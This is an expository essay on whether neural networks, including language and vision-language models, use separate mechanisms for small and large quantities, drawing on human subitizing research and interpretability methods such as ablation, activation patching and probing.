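# Testing whether a neural network uses distinct mechanisms for small and large quantities

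## The question and its rival answers

Numerosity is the number of items in a set, and people judge it far better in small sets than in large ones. Adults who glimpse up to about four dots can name the number with almost no mistakes. *Subitizing, unlike estimation, does not process sets in parallel* reports an error rate below 3%. They also answer quickly. According to *Task-irrelevant spatial dividers facilitate counting and numerosity estimation*, each additional item within this range adds about 50 to 80 milliseconds, compared with 200 to 300 from five items on, when people have to count. If there is no time to count, people estimate, and their estimates vary more as the number grows.

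Psychologists call the fast, nearly errorless naming of the number of items in a small set subitizing. The term dates from 1949, and researchers have never fully agreed on how many items it covers. *Numerical Cognition after Brain Injury* reports one proposal of six and another of three, but the usual figure is roughly four.

For larger sets, most accounts assume an approximate number system, which estimates quantity noisily, without words or counting. *Electrophysiological Signatures of Numerosity Encoding in a Delayed Match-to-Sample Task* describes the common model of this system, a mental number line on which each quantity occupies a bell-shaped region instead of a point. These regions overlap more as the numbers grow, so people easily tell 10 dots from 20 but have trouble telling 70 from 80, although both pairs differ by 10. How easily people tell two quantities apart depends on their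 ratio, a regularity known as Weber's law.

The Weber fraction puts a figure on the noise. It is the spread of the estimates divided by the true quantity:

w = σ(n) / n

where σ(n) is the standard deviation of the estimates for n items. If error grows in proportion to size, w is the same for every n. When Revkin, Piazza and colleagues, in *Does Subitizing Reflect Numerical Estimation?*, had adults name arrays of 10, 20 and so on up to 80 dots, the spread came to about 0.23 of the average answer. Someone with that figure who sees 20 dots again and again gives answers with a standard deviation of four or five, and at 70 dots it is about 16. When the same people named sets of one to eight dots, their average was only 0.05.

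Researchers have long disputed whether the change at about four marks a border between two mechanisms. Revkin and colleagues think it does, because people named the number of dots in sets of one to four far more precisely than proportional error allows. Vetter, Butterworth and Bahrami (2008), in *Modulating Attentional Load Affects Numerosity Estimation*, argue for a single mechanism because a second task that took up people's attention made them much worse at naming the size of small sets, and also worse with large ones. This argument seems weaker, since the same task would impair two separate mechanisms if both needed attention. Izard, Dehaene-Lambertz and Dehaene (2008), in *Distinct Cerebral Pathways for Object Identity and Number in Human Infants*, found no break between small and large numbers in how three-month-old infants' brains responded to a change of number.

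Such arguments are indirect, because nobody can remove a chosen part of a healthy person's number sense and then put it back. An experimenter can do this with an artificial neural network, and can repeat the same input as often as necessary. So it makes sense to ask whether a network uses the same mechanism for 3 and for 30. No published study seems to have carried out the whole test for small versus large quantities in a language model. Much of the relevant evidence comes from vision networks, human experiments and tests of other distinctions.

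Such a test uses a small range and a large range of quantities, for example 1 to 4 and 20 to 80. The experimenter picks these ranges, and the network may divide the numbers at a different place or not at all.

### The parts of a network and three ways of testing them

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token as a vector, a long list of numbers called activations. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer reads a token's vector and adds to it. This running total is called the residual stream. Attention heads add information from other tokens, while the neurons of the MLP (multilayer perceptron) add information computed from one token's vector at a time. After the last layer, the network turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token. Convolutional vision networks also have layers and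 neurons, but no attention heads. Each layer scans the image, or the previous layer's output, with small filters and passes the result to the next layer.

A component is any part of a network that an experimenter can intervene on, such as a neuron, an attention head, a layer or a subspace. A subspace is a set of directions in activation space, and it may involve every neuron a little. A mechanism is a set of components and the procedure they use to carry out a computation. The definition includes the procedure because the same components can implement different procedures on different inputs, and separate sets of components can implement the same procedure.

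A probe is a simple model, often a linear one, that an experimenter trains to read a quantity from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the quantity, but the network may not use that information.

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, an average over many inputs, or its value from another input. The experimenter leaves the rest of the network as it was and checks which answers go wrong. If ablating one component impairs answers for one range of quantities but not the other, the result is a single dissociation. A double dissociation needs two ablations, one that mainly impairs the small range and another that mainly impairs the large range.

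In activation patching, the experimenter runs the same network on two inputs, a donor and a recipient, and copies a component's activations from the donor run into the recipient run. The remaining layers then compute the output. For example, the donor image might show 3 objects and the recipient image 30. If patching changes the answer from 30 to 3, the copied activations carried the quantity in a form that the later layers could use.

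### Three things called quantity

To count the fruits in "apple, pear, plum", a language model has to combine information from several tokens, and in a transformer only the attention heads can move information between tokens. A larger quantity also means a longer list, which takes up more text and puts its first item further from the question. Comparing small and large quantities therefore also means comparing short and long texts, and a component that fails on 40 items may have trouble with distance rather than number.

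Judging the number of objects in an image is the task closest to human subitizing, and its difficulty lies in picking out what counts as an object. In *Zero-shot counting with a dual-stream neural network model*, Thompson, Sheahan and colleagues (2024) trained networks to report how many letters, from one to five, an image contained. An ordinary convolutional network got 99.9% of new images right when it had trained on the same letters, but its accuracy fell to 63.0% when both the letters and their brightness were unfamiliar. A second network, which received a series of glimpses of the image and the location of each glimpse through a separate input, still got 97.1% right. A near-perfect score on familiar letters is therefore poor evidence that a network represents number separately from the appearance of the objects it counts. The counts all lie in or near the subitizing range, so the experiment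 cannot compare small quantities with large ones.

Thompson and colleagues also report "lesions" of their second network. It scored 48.0% on the unfamiliar images without the locations and 80.4% without the contents of the glimpses. But they withheld the input during training as well as testing, so these scores measure how well a network can learn to count without that input. This is not ablation in the sense defined above, which tests what a component does in a network that has already learned.

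A written numeral is different again, because "3" and "80" state their values and there is nothing to count. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, gave four language models sentences containing the numbers 1 to 9, as digits or as words, and compared the activations. Numbers closer in value tended to have more similar activations. Something like a number line therefore appears in networks that read numerals, but these networks never had to perceive the quantity. If such a network handled 3 better than 80, the cause might be that 3 is more common in its training text, or that the network reads longer numerals in pieces, and neither would be subitizing. A finding about one of the three tasks is weak evidence about another until someone has run the same intervention on both.

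### What makes two mechanisms distinct

If a network gives different answers for 3 and 30, its activations must differ somewhere, so a difference in activations is weak evidence of distinct mechanisms. Even a clear separation between subspaces can mislead. In one model, Hu and colleagues found that the activations for different number tasks lay mostly in different subspaces, with overlaps typically below 0.2 out of a maximum of 1. Yet linear transformations brought the activations into close agreement, with correlations mostly between 0.80 and 0.90. Evidently, the same arrangement of numbers can appear in several subspaces. They did not ablate or patch anything, so their measurements don't show whether the network depends on each subspace separately.

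A better criterion comes from experimental psychology. Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, counts two parts of a process as modules if and only if they are separately modifiable, meaning that each can be changed without changing the other. An experimenter shows this by finding one factor that affects part A but not part B, and another that affects B but not A, which Sternberg calls selective influence. For example, when someone listens for a faint tone, making the tone louder changes how well they can hear it, whereas paying them more for each correct "yes" changes how ready they are to say yes. Hearing and deciding are separately modifiable if the loudness doesn't affect how ready the listener is to say yes and the payment doesn't affect how well they hear.

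Two mechanisms are distinct if each can change without the other changing. Here the mechanisms are the supposed ones for small and large quantities, and the two factors are interventions on two sets of the network's components. The obvious test is a double dissociation by ablation, which three conditions in Sternberg's account make more demanding than it looks.

Sternberg requires the lack of influence to hold at every level of the other factor. Ablating the large-range components should therefore leave performance on 1, 2, 3 and 4 unchanged, whatever else the experimenter has done to the small-range components. An average over the small range could hide a loss at 4. A small test set could also miss a real loss, and the experimenter would then take the failure to detect it as evidence of independence.

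Sternberg also distinguishes pure measures, which reflect only one part, from composite measures, which reflect several. The error rate on small quantities is rarely a pure measure of a small-range mechanism, because every answer also depends on the components that process the question and produce the number. With a composite measure, the experimenter has to know or test how the contributions combine. Reaction times, for instance, may be the sum of the durations of successive stages. In a network, contributions that add up in the final scores do not add up in the percentage of correct answers, because the right number's score can fall a long way before a wrong number's score exceeds it.

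The last difficulty is the direction of the inference. Sternberg starts with modules and works out what data they would produce. *How to discover modules in mind and brain* (2011), a comment on one of his later papers, points out that experimenters usually want to start with a pattern of data and infer whether more than one module is at work. A pattern shows that there are two mechanisms only if they predict it and the rival explanations don't, so one needs to know what the rivals are.

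### Six rival answers

The simplest is one estimator. A single mechanism handles every quantity, and its precision falls as the quantity grows. It can still look exact on small sets, because a small spread hardly ever carries an estimate past the halfway point to the next whole number. Suppose the estimates of n have a normal distribution around n with standard deviation w × n, and the network rounds to the nearest whole number. It then gives the right answer with probability

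P(correct) = 2Φ(0.5 / (w × n)) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With w = 0.1 the estimator is practically always right about 1, right 99% of the time about 2, 90% about 3, 79% about 4 and 47% about 8. The decline is smooth and already well under way at 4. To keep the errors at 4 below 3%, w would have to be under about 0.06, roughly a quarter of the figure that Revkin and colleagues measured for large sets. There is a subtler version in which the estimator has a limited amount of precision to spend and spends it first on the numbers that come up most often. Since small numbers are the commonest, they come out exact and larger ones scatter. One mechanism can thus produce a visible bend in the error curve.

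One procedure may also use many value-tuned units, each of which responds most to one quantity and less to quantities further from it. A unit tuned to 3, for example, responds somewhat to 2 and 4 and hardly at all to 30. The network reads all the units by one rule, perhaps by taking the preferred value of the most active unit. Ablating the units tuned to 3 damages answers about 3 and spares answers about 30, and ablating the units tuned to 30 does the opposite. Taken literally, the criterion of separate modifiability would therefore find a separate module for nearly every number. The evidence against two mechanisms is that the damage decreases gradually around each ablated unit's preferred number, with no special border between small and large. A test that uses only 1 to 4 and 20 to 80 cannot detect this pattern because it omits the numbers in between.

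The network may have two mechanisms that share a part. They might start from the same representation of quantity and process it differently, or compute their answers separately and output them through the same components. Ablating the shared part would then impair performance on both small and large quantities, while ablating one of the separate parts would impair performance on only one range. An experimenter who ablated only the shared part would conclude that the network has a single mechanism.

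The most extreme answer is that the network has two separate mechanisms. Hardly any network can have them in a strict sense, because small and large quantities usually enter through the same first layer and leave through the same last one. This answer therefore has to mean that the components that compute the quantity between those layers have little or nothing in common, and the boundary between it and the previous answer is a matter of degree. The error curve need not show a break, since the two mechanisms could be equally precise where one takes over from the other. An activation that represents 3 in the small-range mechanism should not represent any particular quantity in the large-range one.

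A network may have no mechanism for large quantities. In that case, it has one exact mechanism with a limit and guesses beyond it, for instance by giving a round number that is common in its training data. Its answers are right for small quantities and wrong for large ones, as they would be if it estimated large quantities poorly. The wrong answers can distinguish the two cases, because estimates are larger for 60 objects than for 30, while guesses are much the same for both. Ablation can destroy the exact mechanism, but a network that guesses has no skill with large quantities for a second ablation to destroy, so an experimenter can find at most a single dissociation.

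The remaining possibility is that the network has a coarse part and an exact part, and uses both for every number. For example, if a network must report 47 and an experimenter patches in only the coarse part of its activations from a run on 82, the answer might change to 87. Patching in only the exact part might change it to 42. Ablating the exact part would leave answers that are nearly right. With a set of two, the coarse part alone may still give the correct answer, but with 47 the answer would be wrong. An experimenter who only marks answers right or wrong could therefore mistake a split by precision for a split by size. Human number sense may be a mixed case, in which a coarse part serves all numbers and an exact part serves only small ones. *Subitizing endures in sequential rather than simultaneous comparison tasks* cites work in which estimation operates even on very few items, and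 *Subitizing, unlike estimation, does not process sets in parallel* suggests that both systems are active for such small sets and that the exact one usually prevails because it is more precise.

The predictions in the table hold for clean interventions on a network in which nothing makes up for the loss of an ablated component.

| Answer | Error curve | Ablation | Exchanged activations |
|---|---|---|---|
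| One estimator | Spread grows smoothly with size; a bend is possible if precision is limited and goes first to common numbers | The same components matter in both ranges; errors appear first where neighbouring numbers are hardest to tell apart | The answer moves to the donor's quantity in both directions, through the same components |
| One procedure over value-tuned units | Smooth, unless the tuning becomes abruptly broader at some number | Damage centres on the values the ablated units prefer and shades off around them | Copying all the units moves the answer; copying some of them leaves two values in competition |
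| Two mechanisms with a shared part | A break can appear where one branch takes over | Loss of the shared part hurts both ranges; loss of a branch hurts one | Exchange between ranges works in the shared part and fails in the branches |
| Two separate mechanisms | Often a break, but none if their precision happens to match | Double dissociation, with few components that matter to both ranges | A small quantity copied into the large-range components has no orderly effect |
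| One exact mechanism with a limit | Almost no errors up to the limit; beyond it the answers hardly follow the true number | The small range can fail alone; the large range has no skill to lose | A small quantity copied into a large-range run brings the small answer; exchange between two large quantities changes little |
| Coarse and exact parts for every number | Near misses and gross errors vary independently | Losing the coarse part gives answers of the wrong size; losing the exact part gives near misses | The coarse part moves the size of the answer, the exact part its last digit |

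### One number line with two readouts

The clearest published illustration of two mechanisms with a shared part is a small vision model. Kondapaneni and Perona (2024), in *A number sense as an emergent property of the manipulating brain*, imagined a child who puts a toy in a bowl, takes one out or shakes the bowl, and watches what happens. Their network received images from before and after an action and had to identify which of the three had occurred. The images showed squares at random positions, with at most three squares during training, and the network never received a number as a label. Two identical copies of a convolutional network mapped the two images to points in a two-dimensional space, and a small classifier compared the points to identify the action.

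The network made less than 1% errors in naming actions with up to three objects, and grew steadily worse beyond three. But when Kondapaneni and Perona gave it images with up to thirty objects and plotted its activations, the points lay along a line, almost perfectly in order of number. The line also appeared when they used as many as 256 dimensions. So the activations contained information about 20 objects that a probe would have been able to read, even though the network's own classifier could not use it to name an action.

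Kondapaneni and Perona read the line in two ways. For small sets, they ran a standard clustering algorithm, which finds dense groups of points without using labels. In the version with squares of varying size and contrast, each number of objects from zero to six formed its own cluster, and larger sets merged into big clusters. Across their experiments, this exact range ended somewhere between five and eight. For sets of any size, they also measured a point's distance from the "zero" end, using the distance between zero and one as the unit. The resulting estimates were within 10 to 15% of the true number for up to thirty objects, and had a slight tendency to be too low, as people's estimates do.

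The clusters give exact answers up to a limit, beyond which distance still gives approximate ones. Kondapaneni and Perona conclude that both sides in the dispute over subitizing are right, because the two abilities use different mechanisms but draw on a common representation. An ablation that scrambled that representation, the line, would ruin both abilities. Disabling the clustering would prevent only the exact naming of small sets, and removing the unit of distance would prevent only estimation.

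They also predict that adaptation (looking at many dots for a while, which distorts later estimates) should affect estimation but not subitizing, because a cluster needs no calibration. This follows if adaptation changes the unit of distance. If it instead moved the points themselves along the line, a set of three could land in the cluster for two or four, and both abilities would suffer. In a network, the experimenter can make either change and would have to report which one they made.

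It is less clear that the model has two mechanisms. The network's only outputs are put, take and shake. Kondapaneni and Perona added both readouts after training, and no part of the network chooses between them. The clustering also depends on a setting, the minimum number of points in a cluster. Values between 5 and 95 made no difference to the first few clusters, but above 95 the algorithm found only zero, one and "more than one". Since the clusters are evenly spaced along the line, rounding the estimated distance to the nearest whole number would presumably name small sets about as well without any clustering. That would be a single estimator, with the same line and much the same errors. Whether one mechanism or two is the better description depends on whether a network that learns to name numbers develops a second readout that an ablation can remove without removing the first.

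## Choosing the numbers and reading the error curve

Before intervening on a network, an experimenter has to find out how well the intact network handles each quantity. The ranges 1 to 4 and 20 to 80 come from research on people, and a network's limit may be different. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) measured how many dots vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, can count with about 80% accuracy. The limit was about 6 dots for Qwen3-VL-8B and about 150 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Gemini can therefore name both 3 and 30 well, but 30 may be so far past Qwen's limit that Qwen only guesses, which would make it impossible to show a double dissociation.

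It is safer to test every whole number from 1 to well past the point where errors begin, and to choose the ranges afterwards. The small range should be one where the network makes almost no errors, and the large range one where it makes errors but its answers still rise with the true number. Testing the numbers in between shows whether accuracy drops at one point or declines steadily, which the two ends alone can't show. These numbers are also needed after an ablation, to detect value-tuned units. An experimenter who places the border where the data happen to dip, and then cites the same data as evidence for it, will too often find a border that doesn't exist. To avoid this, the experimenter can choose the border using half of the inputs and test it on the other half.

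Each number also needs many different inputs. After 50 answers without a mistake, the true error rate could still be about 6%. Showing that it is below the 3% that people achieve in the subitizing range takes about 100 such answers. A language model that always outputs its most probable token gives the same answer to the same prompt, so the inputs must differ in some way that doesn't affect the count, such as which items are in the list. Testing each number only once can mislead. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models how often a letter occurred in lists such as "a, a, a", trying each length in turn. In 284 of 296 measurements, the first wrong answer was an isolated slip, and the model was right again on some longer list.

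### What else changes with size

An experimenter can separate the number of items from the length of the list by putting 4 or 40 copies of the target letter among other letters, in lists of 50 or 100 letters. Dai and Fan tested six open-weight models (models whose parameters are public) on mixed lists of this kind. Probes could read the number of targets and the total length along nearly perpendicular directions in the activations, so the networks represent the two separately. But the models answered only 10% to 48% of the mixed lists correctly, at counts that gave them little trouble in plain lists. Picking out the targets is evidently a separate difficulty from counting them, so the experimenter needs both kinds of list.

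Separators are a less obvious problem, because a network might count the commas instead of the items. When Dai and Fan replaced the commas with section signs, Claude Sonnet 5's limit fell from 89 items to 19. In their tests of eleven combinations of item and separator on 16 models, the choice of model explained 77% of the variance in the logarithm of the limit, and the combination explained only 6%. This suggests that rankings of models depend little on the combination, but a single model's limit can change a lot, so anyone studying one model should repeat the test with several items and separators before saying where the border lies.

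The answer can cause trouble too. Depending on the tokenizer, "80" may be one token or two, and a number written in two tokens offers two chances to go wrong. One can pick a model that has a single token for every number in the test, or ask for the answer in another format. When Dai and Fan asked for number words instead of digits, the limits of the seven models that complied came to between 0.80 and 1.28 times their old values, with a median of 1.00. If the task itself consists of reading numerals, the experimenter can write "03" so that it has as many digits as "80", although padded numerals are rare in ordinary text and a network may handle them oddly. (A network may also represent a number digit by digit, which is a different kind of split from one between small and large.)

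Small numbers are also far more common in training data. Testolin, Hou and Zorzi (2025), in *Visual enumeration remains challenging for multimodal generative AI*, counted the numbers of objects mentioned in the captions of two large image collections, and found that their frequency falls steeply with size, following a power law. The exceptions are 20, 30 and 40, which are more common than the trend predicts. They allow an easy check, because a network should do better at 30 than at 28 or 32 if practice explains its accuracy. A more thorough control is to train a small network that sees every number equally often.

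A network may do well on sets of 30 simply because it often answers "30". Two of the older models in the study by Testolin and colleagues, ViLT and BLIP-2, tended to answer 4 or 6 whatever the image showed, and a network that always answers "4" is right about every set of four. Testolin and colleagues borrowed a safeguard from research on children, in which a child counts as knowing a number n if they answer n for at least 67% of sets of n and for fewer than 50% of other sets. The second condition is lenient, since it lets a network answer n for almost half of the other sets. It is better to tabulate all the answers for each true number, and to do so again after an ablation, which can change the network's preference for certain answers as well as its ability to judge number.

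In images, more objects of the same size cover more area. If the experimenter shrinks them to keep the total area constant, size becomes a clue to number, and if all the objects have to fit within the same outline, they crowd together. No single set of images removes all these clues, so the experimenter needs several sets that each remove a different one. *Numerosity VLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this approach, with 10,800 images of 1 to 100 objects. The four best of its seven models got 77.8% right when objects had a fixed size and random positions, 79.1% when the total area was constant, and 77.7% when the outline was constant. Crowding seems to matter little on average, though an average over all numbers could hide an effect on the largest ones.

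### What one proportional mechanism predicts

Once the controls are in place, the experimenter can compare the error curve with the one a single estimator would produce. An estimator with a Weber fraction of 0.15, a standard value for adults, has a standard deviation of 0.45 for 3 items. If it rounds each estimate to the nearest whole number, it gives the wrong answer when the estimate is off by more than 0.5, or 1.1 standard deviations. By the formula given earlier, this happens about 27% of the time.

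Now suppose the sets contain 10, 20, 30 or 40 items and the estimator may answer only in tens. Its standard deviation at 30 is ten times larger than at 3, but so is the distance to the halfway point, which is 5 instead of 0.5. These factors cancel, so the estimator is exactly as accurate at 30 as at 3.

| Items | Correct, naming 1, 2, 3, 4 | Correct, naming 10, 20, 30, 40 to the nearest whole number | Correct, naming 10, 20, 30, 40 in tens |
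|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 10 | over 99% | 26% | over 99% |
| 2 or 20 | 90% | 13% | 90% |
| 3 or 30 | 73% | 9% | 73% |
| 4 or 40 | 60% | 7% | 60% |

So a single mechanism would produce a large gap in error rate between 3 and 30 in ordinary naming, but errorless naming at 3 and 4 needs a further explanation.

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of precision, because it stays near 100% until the spread is wide enough to reach a neighbouring number. The experimenter should also plot the spread of the answers divided by their mean, which a proportional estimator keeps constant. An equivalent check, which Testolin, Hou and Zorzi (2024) used in *Visual Enumeration is Challenging for Large-scale Generative AI*, an earlier version of their study, is to fit the line

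log s(n) = α + β log m(n)

where m(n) is the mean answer for n items and s(n) measures its variability. Proportional error gives a slope β of 1. If a network never errs on some numbers, their variability is zero and has no logarithm, so the fit has to leave them out. Unfortunately, those are the numbers in dispute.

### The matched-ratio test and a reply to it

Revkin and colleagues based their experiment on the fact that multiplying two numbers by ten leaves their ratio unchanged. Eighteen adults named 1 to 8 dots in one task and 10 to 80 in the other, where they could answer only in tens. They had one second to respond, and a flickering pattern replaced the dots to prevent further counting. Since untrained people underestimate large sets, the participants studied labelled examples before each block and received feedback after every trial. If one proportional mechanism handled both ranges,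 the two error curves should have had the same shape.

People made practically no errors on 1 to 4 dots, but were often wrong about 20 and 30. Revkin and colleagues also estimated each person's Weber fraction from a separate task, in which people judged which of two large arrays had more dots. The average was 0.18, at which a proportional estimator would misname about half of all sets of four. People with a smaller Weber fraction gave more precise answers for the tens and for sets of 5 to 7, but not for sets of 2 to 4. This may mean that small sets don't depend on the estimator at all, although people made so few errors on them that their precision could not have differed much.

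In the comparison experiment in *Subitizing endures in sequential rather than simultaneous comparison tasks*, people only had to judge which of two sets had more dots. With 6 to 32 dots, they made more errors as the ratio approached 1. When the sets appeared one after the other and had fewer than five dots, they made no errors at any ratio. This partly answers the objection that people have had more practice with the words "three" and "four" than with judging that a set contains thirty.

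These results count against an estimator whose error is proportional to the number everywhere. They do not show that there are two mechanisms, as Cheyette and Piantadosi (2020) argue in *A unified account of numerosity perception*. They derive the human pattern from a single system that can take in only a limited amount of information and uses it as well as possible. Cheyette, Wu and Piantadosi, who later extended the model to whole scenes, state the limit as a bound on how far looking can change what one expected to see. Applied to numbers, it says

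Σₖ Q(k | n) log₂ [Q(k | n) / P(k)] ≤ B

where P(k) is how common the number k is, Q(k | n) is the probability of representing n items as k, and B is the capacity in bits. Within this bound, the system chooses the Q that makes its expected error as small as possible.

To represent n exactly, Q must put all its probability on n. The sum then reduces to log₂(1 / P(n)), so rarer numbers need more bits. If, for illustration, a number's frequency is inversely proportional to its square, representing 3 exactly takes 3.9 bits, 4 takes 4.7, 5 takes 5.4 and 30 takes 10.5. A system with a capacity of 5 bits would be exact up to 4 and make errors from 5 on. This system has no mechanism specific to small sets, but it would still fail the matched-ratio test as people do, because 3 is more common than 30 even though both are equally far from their neighbours in proportion.

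The account predicts that more information will improve judgements of both small and large sets, and Cheyette and Piantadosi tested it in four preregistered experiments. *Enumerating the forest before the trees* reports a result that is harder to reconcile with the account. To be right 75% of the time, people needed to see one item for 32 milliseconds, two for 73, three for 110 and four for 209, whereas their estimates of larger sets were about 80% correct however long they looked. This suggests two processes, only one of which needs the extra time, but the estimation task may be too coarse to register an improvement.

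A network allows a more direct test, because the experimenter can choose how often each number appears in training. One could train one copy mostly on small numbers and another mostly on 21 to 24. If a limited capacity explains the exact range, the second copy should become exact at 21 to 24 and worse at 3 and 4. If the exact range instead comes from a mechanism that can only track a few individual objects, it should stay at small numbers in both copies.

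### Language models that lose count

Language models' error curves look different from people's. Dai and Fan's counting study, first published in May 2026 as *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, initially covered 126 model variants. The models counted correctly up to some limit and then suddenly gave answers far from the truth, often round numbers such as 500 or 1000. In the revised study of 205 models, the limits that could be determined were typically about 50 items and at most 627.

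To locate the limit, Dai and Fan assume that a model is right with probability p₁ up to some length τ and with probability p₂ beyond it, where p₁ is above one half and p₂ below. They choose the τ that makes the observed answers most likely, and accept it only if two rates fit sufficiently better than one. This method measures a limit well, but its result would be weak evidence of a sudden break in accuracy. If the proportional estimator in the worked example named every number from 1 to 20 equally often, the best-fitting τ would be 4, even though its accuracy declines smoothly. Dai and Fan note that their fit doesn't show that the true rate changes in a single step.

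The width of the fall in accuracy is better evidence. In the models tested repeatedly, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% over a range typically a tenth of the limit, or about ten items for a model that fails at 100. A proportional estimator with 50% accuracy at 100 items would fall to 80% at about 53 items and to 20% at about 266. So these models are not proportional estimators, at least on this task.

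Their behavior past the limit is less clear. Answers that cluster at the same round numbers regardless of list length look like guesses, which we would expect from an exact mechanism with a limit. But the revised study also found wrong answers that rise with the true count and miss it by a constant amount. Of the 47 errors Gemini 3.7 Flash made past its limit, 32 were exactly 100 too low. A model that was guessing would not get the last two digits right so often. However, Gemini writes hidden reasoning before it answers, and may have lost the hundred there. Studying components is simpler with reasoning switched off, because the network then computes the count in a single pass before it begins to answer.

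Dai and Fan also examined the activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model that made its first error at 27 items and then kept answering 60 and later 100. In the successful runs, the activations just before the answer contained a direction along which the count increased linearly. This order disappeared at the length where the answers went wrong. They then patched activations from lists of 1 to 26 items into a run on a list of 10. Replacing the activations of the list items changed the answer most around layer 31 of 62, while replacing those of the last token before the answer changed it only from about layer 51. The model seems to build up the count across the list and move it to the end of the prompt in later layers. Because Gemma could count all the donor lists, the experiment cannot show whether longer lists involve other mechanisms.

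In the revised study, however, Dai and Fan found that a probe on an early layer still distinguished longer lists past the limit in six other open-weight models. In five of them, the probe's reading rose with the true count at 0.3 to 0.5 times the earlier rate, while the reading at the last layer fell as the count rose. The early layer therefore keeps some information about size even when the exact count is lost, and later layers lose or overwrite that information.

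There is little sign that the models use it. In three of the six, shifting the activations of all the list items along the count directions moved the answer by 0.2 to 0.5 per item of shift below the limit, and by 0.1 or less past it. The other three models did not respond even below the limit. Dai and Fan also found a late subspace that carries the answer whether the model has counted, copied or looked up a number. Ablating it would ruin small and large answers alike, and would not show how the model arrived at them.

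### Vision-language models

On Fu and colleagues' images, the four better models got 94.94% right for 1 to 4 objects, 85.56% for 5 to 20 and 52.15% for 20 to 100. This resembles subitizing followed by estimation, but the models could only choose from the twelve numbers in the test: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 11, 18, 29, 46, 74 and 100. From 5 on, each number is roughly one and a half times the one before, so the large numbers are proportionally farther apart than 3, 4 and 5 and therefore easier to distinguish.

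An estimator with a Weber fraction of 0.15 that picked the nearest option would be right about 60% of the time for 4 objects and 87% for 46. The models were instead less accurate on large sets, which rules out proportional error around the correct value. This is not yet evidence of a second mechanism, because all the models underestimated sets of more than 50 objects. Untrained people do this too, and part of the models' drop in accuracy may come from how they translate a quantity into a number word.

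Probe results from the same study fit that reading. Fu and colleagues could decode the number of objects from early layers of the image encoder in both good and bad models. The models differed mainly in the later language layers, where the worse ones lost this information. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that these probes show only correlations.

Testolin and colleagues let models freely name the number of objects in sets of 1 to 10. The best model, Qwen2.5-VL with 72 billion parameters, was right 89% of the time, and GPT-4V 74%. None of the models counted reliably beyond 4 by a criterion borrowed from research on children, but the scale ends at "4-knower". In an earlier version of the paper, GPT-4V had practically the same accuracy and was classified as a "six-knower". At least for GPT-4V, the border at 4 seems to come from the scoring rather than from a subitizing limit.

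They also compared the models' answers with those of an ideal observer who makes no errors up to 4 and has a Weber fraction of 0.15 above that. The correlations for the large models were about 0.9. LLaVA, which got only 37% right, still reached 0.85, presumably because any model whose answers roughly follow the true number will correlate with the observer. A slope of 1 in the logarithmic fit for one set of images is also weak evidence of a human-like estimator. GPT-4V's slope was close to 1 for images of people and butterflies but 0.73 for dots, and ViLT, which gave stereotyped answers, had slopes near 1 for some kinds of object.

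### What to do with a break

If accuracy still drops suddenly after the controls, the network is not using a single estimator with a constant Weber fraction. It could be using one system of limited capacity, two mechanisms, or one exact mechanism that stops working above some quantity. The wrong answers can help to identify the last of these. A smooth curve could also come from more than one mechanism, so the experimenter should run ablations in either case.

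A sharp break in the error curve makes it easier to test whether different components handle small and large quantities. If Gemma starts to fail at 27 items, researchers can compare which components matter for lists of 25 and 29 items before comparing lists of 3 and 30. Lists of 25 and 29 items are almost the same length, their numbers are about equally common, and both answers have two digits. If different components matter on the two sides of the break, the difference is therefore much less likely to come from list length, number frequency or digit count. This does not work if the break falls at 10 or 100, where the numerals gain a digit.

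## Finding candidate components

A language model with a few billion parameters has hundreds of attention heads and hundreds of thousands of neurons. Ablating them one at a time is slow, and ablating every possible group is impossible, so an experimenter needs a quicker way to find the components worth testing. The aim is to make two short lists of candidates, one for the small range and one for the large, with some components possibly on both.

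Finding candidate components requires a separate score for small and large quantities. If the search averages over all quantities from 1 to 80, a head that matters only for 3 will look unimportant, and a high score could come from either range. When a method compares two inputs, both should come from the same range, for example 2 against 3 and 20 against 30, which have the same ratio. Comparing 3 with 30 gives a score that can't be assigned to either range.

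### Probing one layer at a time

A probe can narrow the search to certain layers. The experimenter trains one probe per layer, usually on the activations of the last token before the answer. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) did this for seven language models in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, using 520 lists of 3 to 15 common words. At the last layer, the probe's rounded prediction was right for 92% to 98% of the lists, while the models answered correctly for 30% to 89%.

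This gap is less informative than it looks, because a probe that is correct on 95% of all lists will probably also be correct on most of the lists a model gets wrong. Ait Hou and colleagues therefore scored the probe only on the lists the model got wrong. It still recovered the true count 85% to 96% of the time, compared with about 7% when they shuffled the labels.

A probe may succeed by reading something that merely grows with the count, such as the length of the prompt or the total black area in images of identical dots. Che, Xue and colleagues (*Counting Circuits*, 2026) warn that with such simple images, a linear probe can easily exceed 99% accuracy before the model has processed the input. A linear probe can also miss a count that is encoded non-linearly or spread across several tokens.

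Probes don't help much in telling one mechanism from two. Kajic and Nematzadeh (2022), in *Probing Representations of Numbers in Vision and Language Models*, concluded that models that combine images and text process small numbers differently from large ones, as biological systems do. But they also found that language contributed strongly to how the models arranged numbers, so some of the difference may come from how people write about small numbers. Also, a different arrangement doesn't require a different mechanism.

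### Tuning curves of single neurons

To narrow the search from a layer to individual neurons, the experimenter can measure each neuron's average response to each number. The resulting tuning curve shows whether the neuron's response increases with the number or peaks at one particular number.

In 2019, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder reported that 9.6% of the 37,632 units in the last convolutional layer of a vision network were selective for number, although the network had only learned to recognise objects. They tested the units on three sets of dot images, each with seven images per number. They counted a unit as selective if its response varied with the number of dots but not significantly with the set. Each selective unit responded most to one number between 1 and 30, and in this respect the units resembled neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys.

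Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the analysis with more images. With 20 images instead of seven, only about 2% of the units were selective, and with 80 none were. With seven images, 12.8% of the units in an untrained network with random weights counted as selective. They concluded that the original finding came from testing too many units with too few images.

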